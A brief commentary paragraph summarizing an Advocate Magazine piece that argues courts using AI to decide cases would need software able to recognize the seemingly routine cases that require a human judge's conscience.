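Courts could try to reserve human judges for difficult cases. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that conscience, the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable, plays little part in most cases, but that a case that looks routine can suddenly require it. Software that decides which cases reach a judge would have to recognize the ones that need a conscience.
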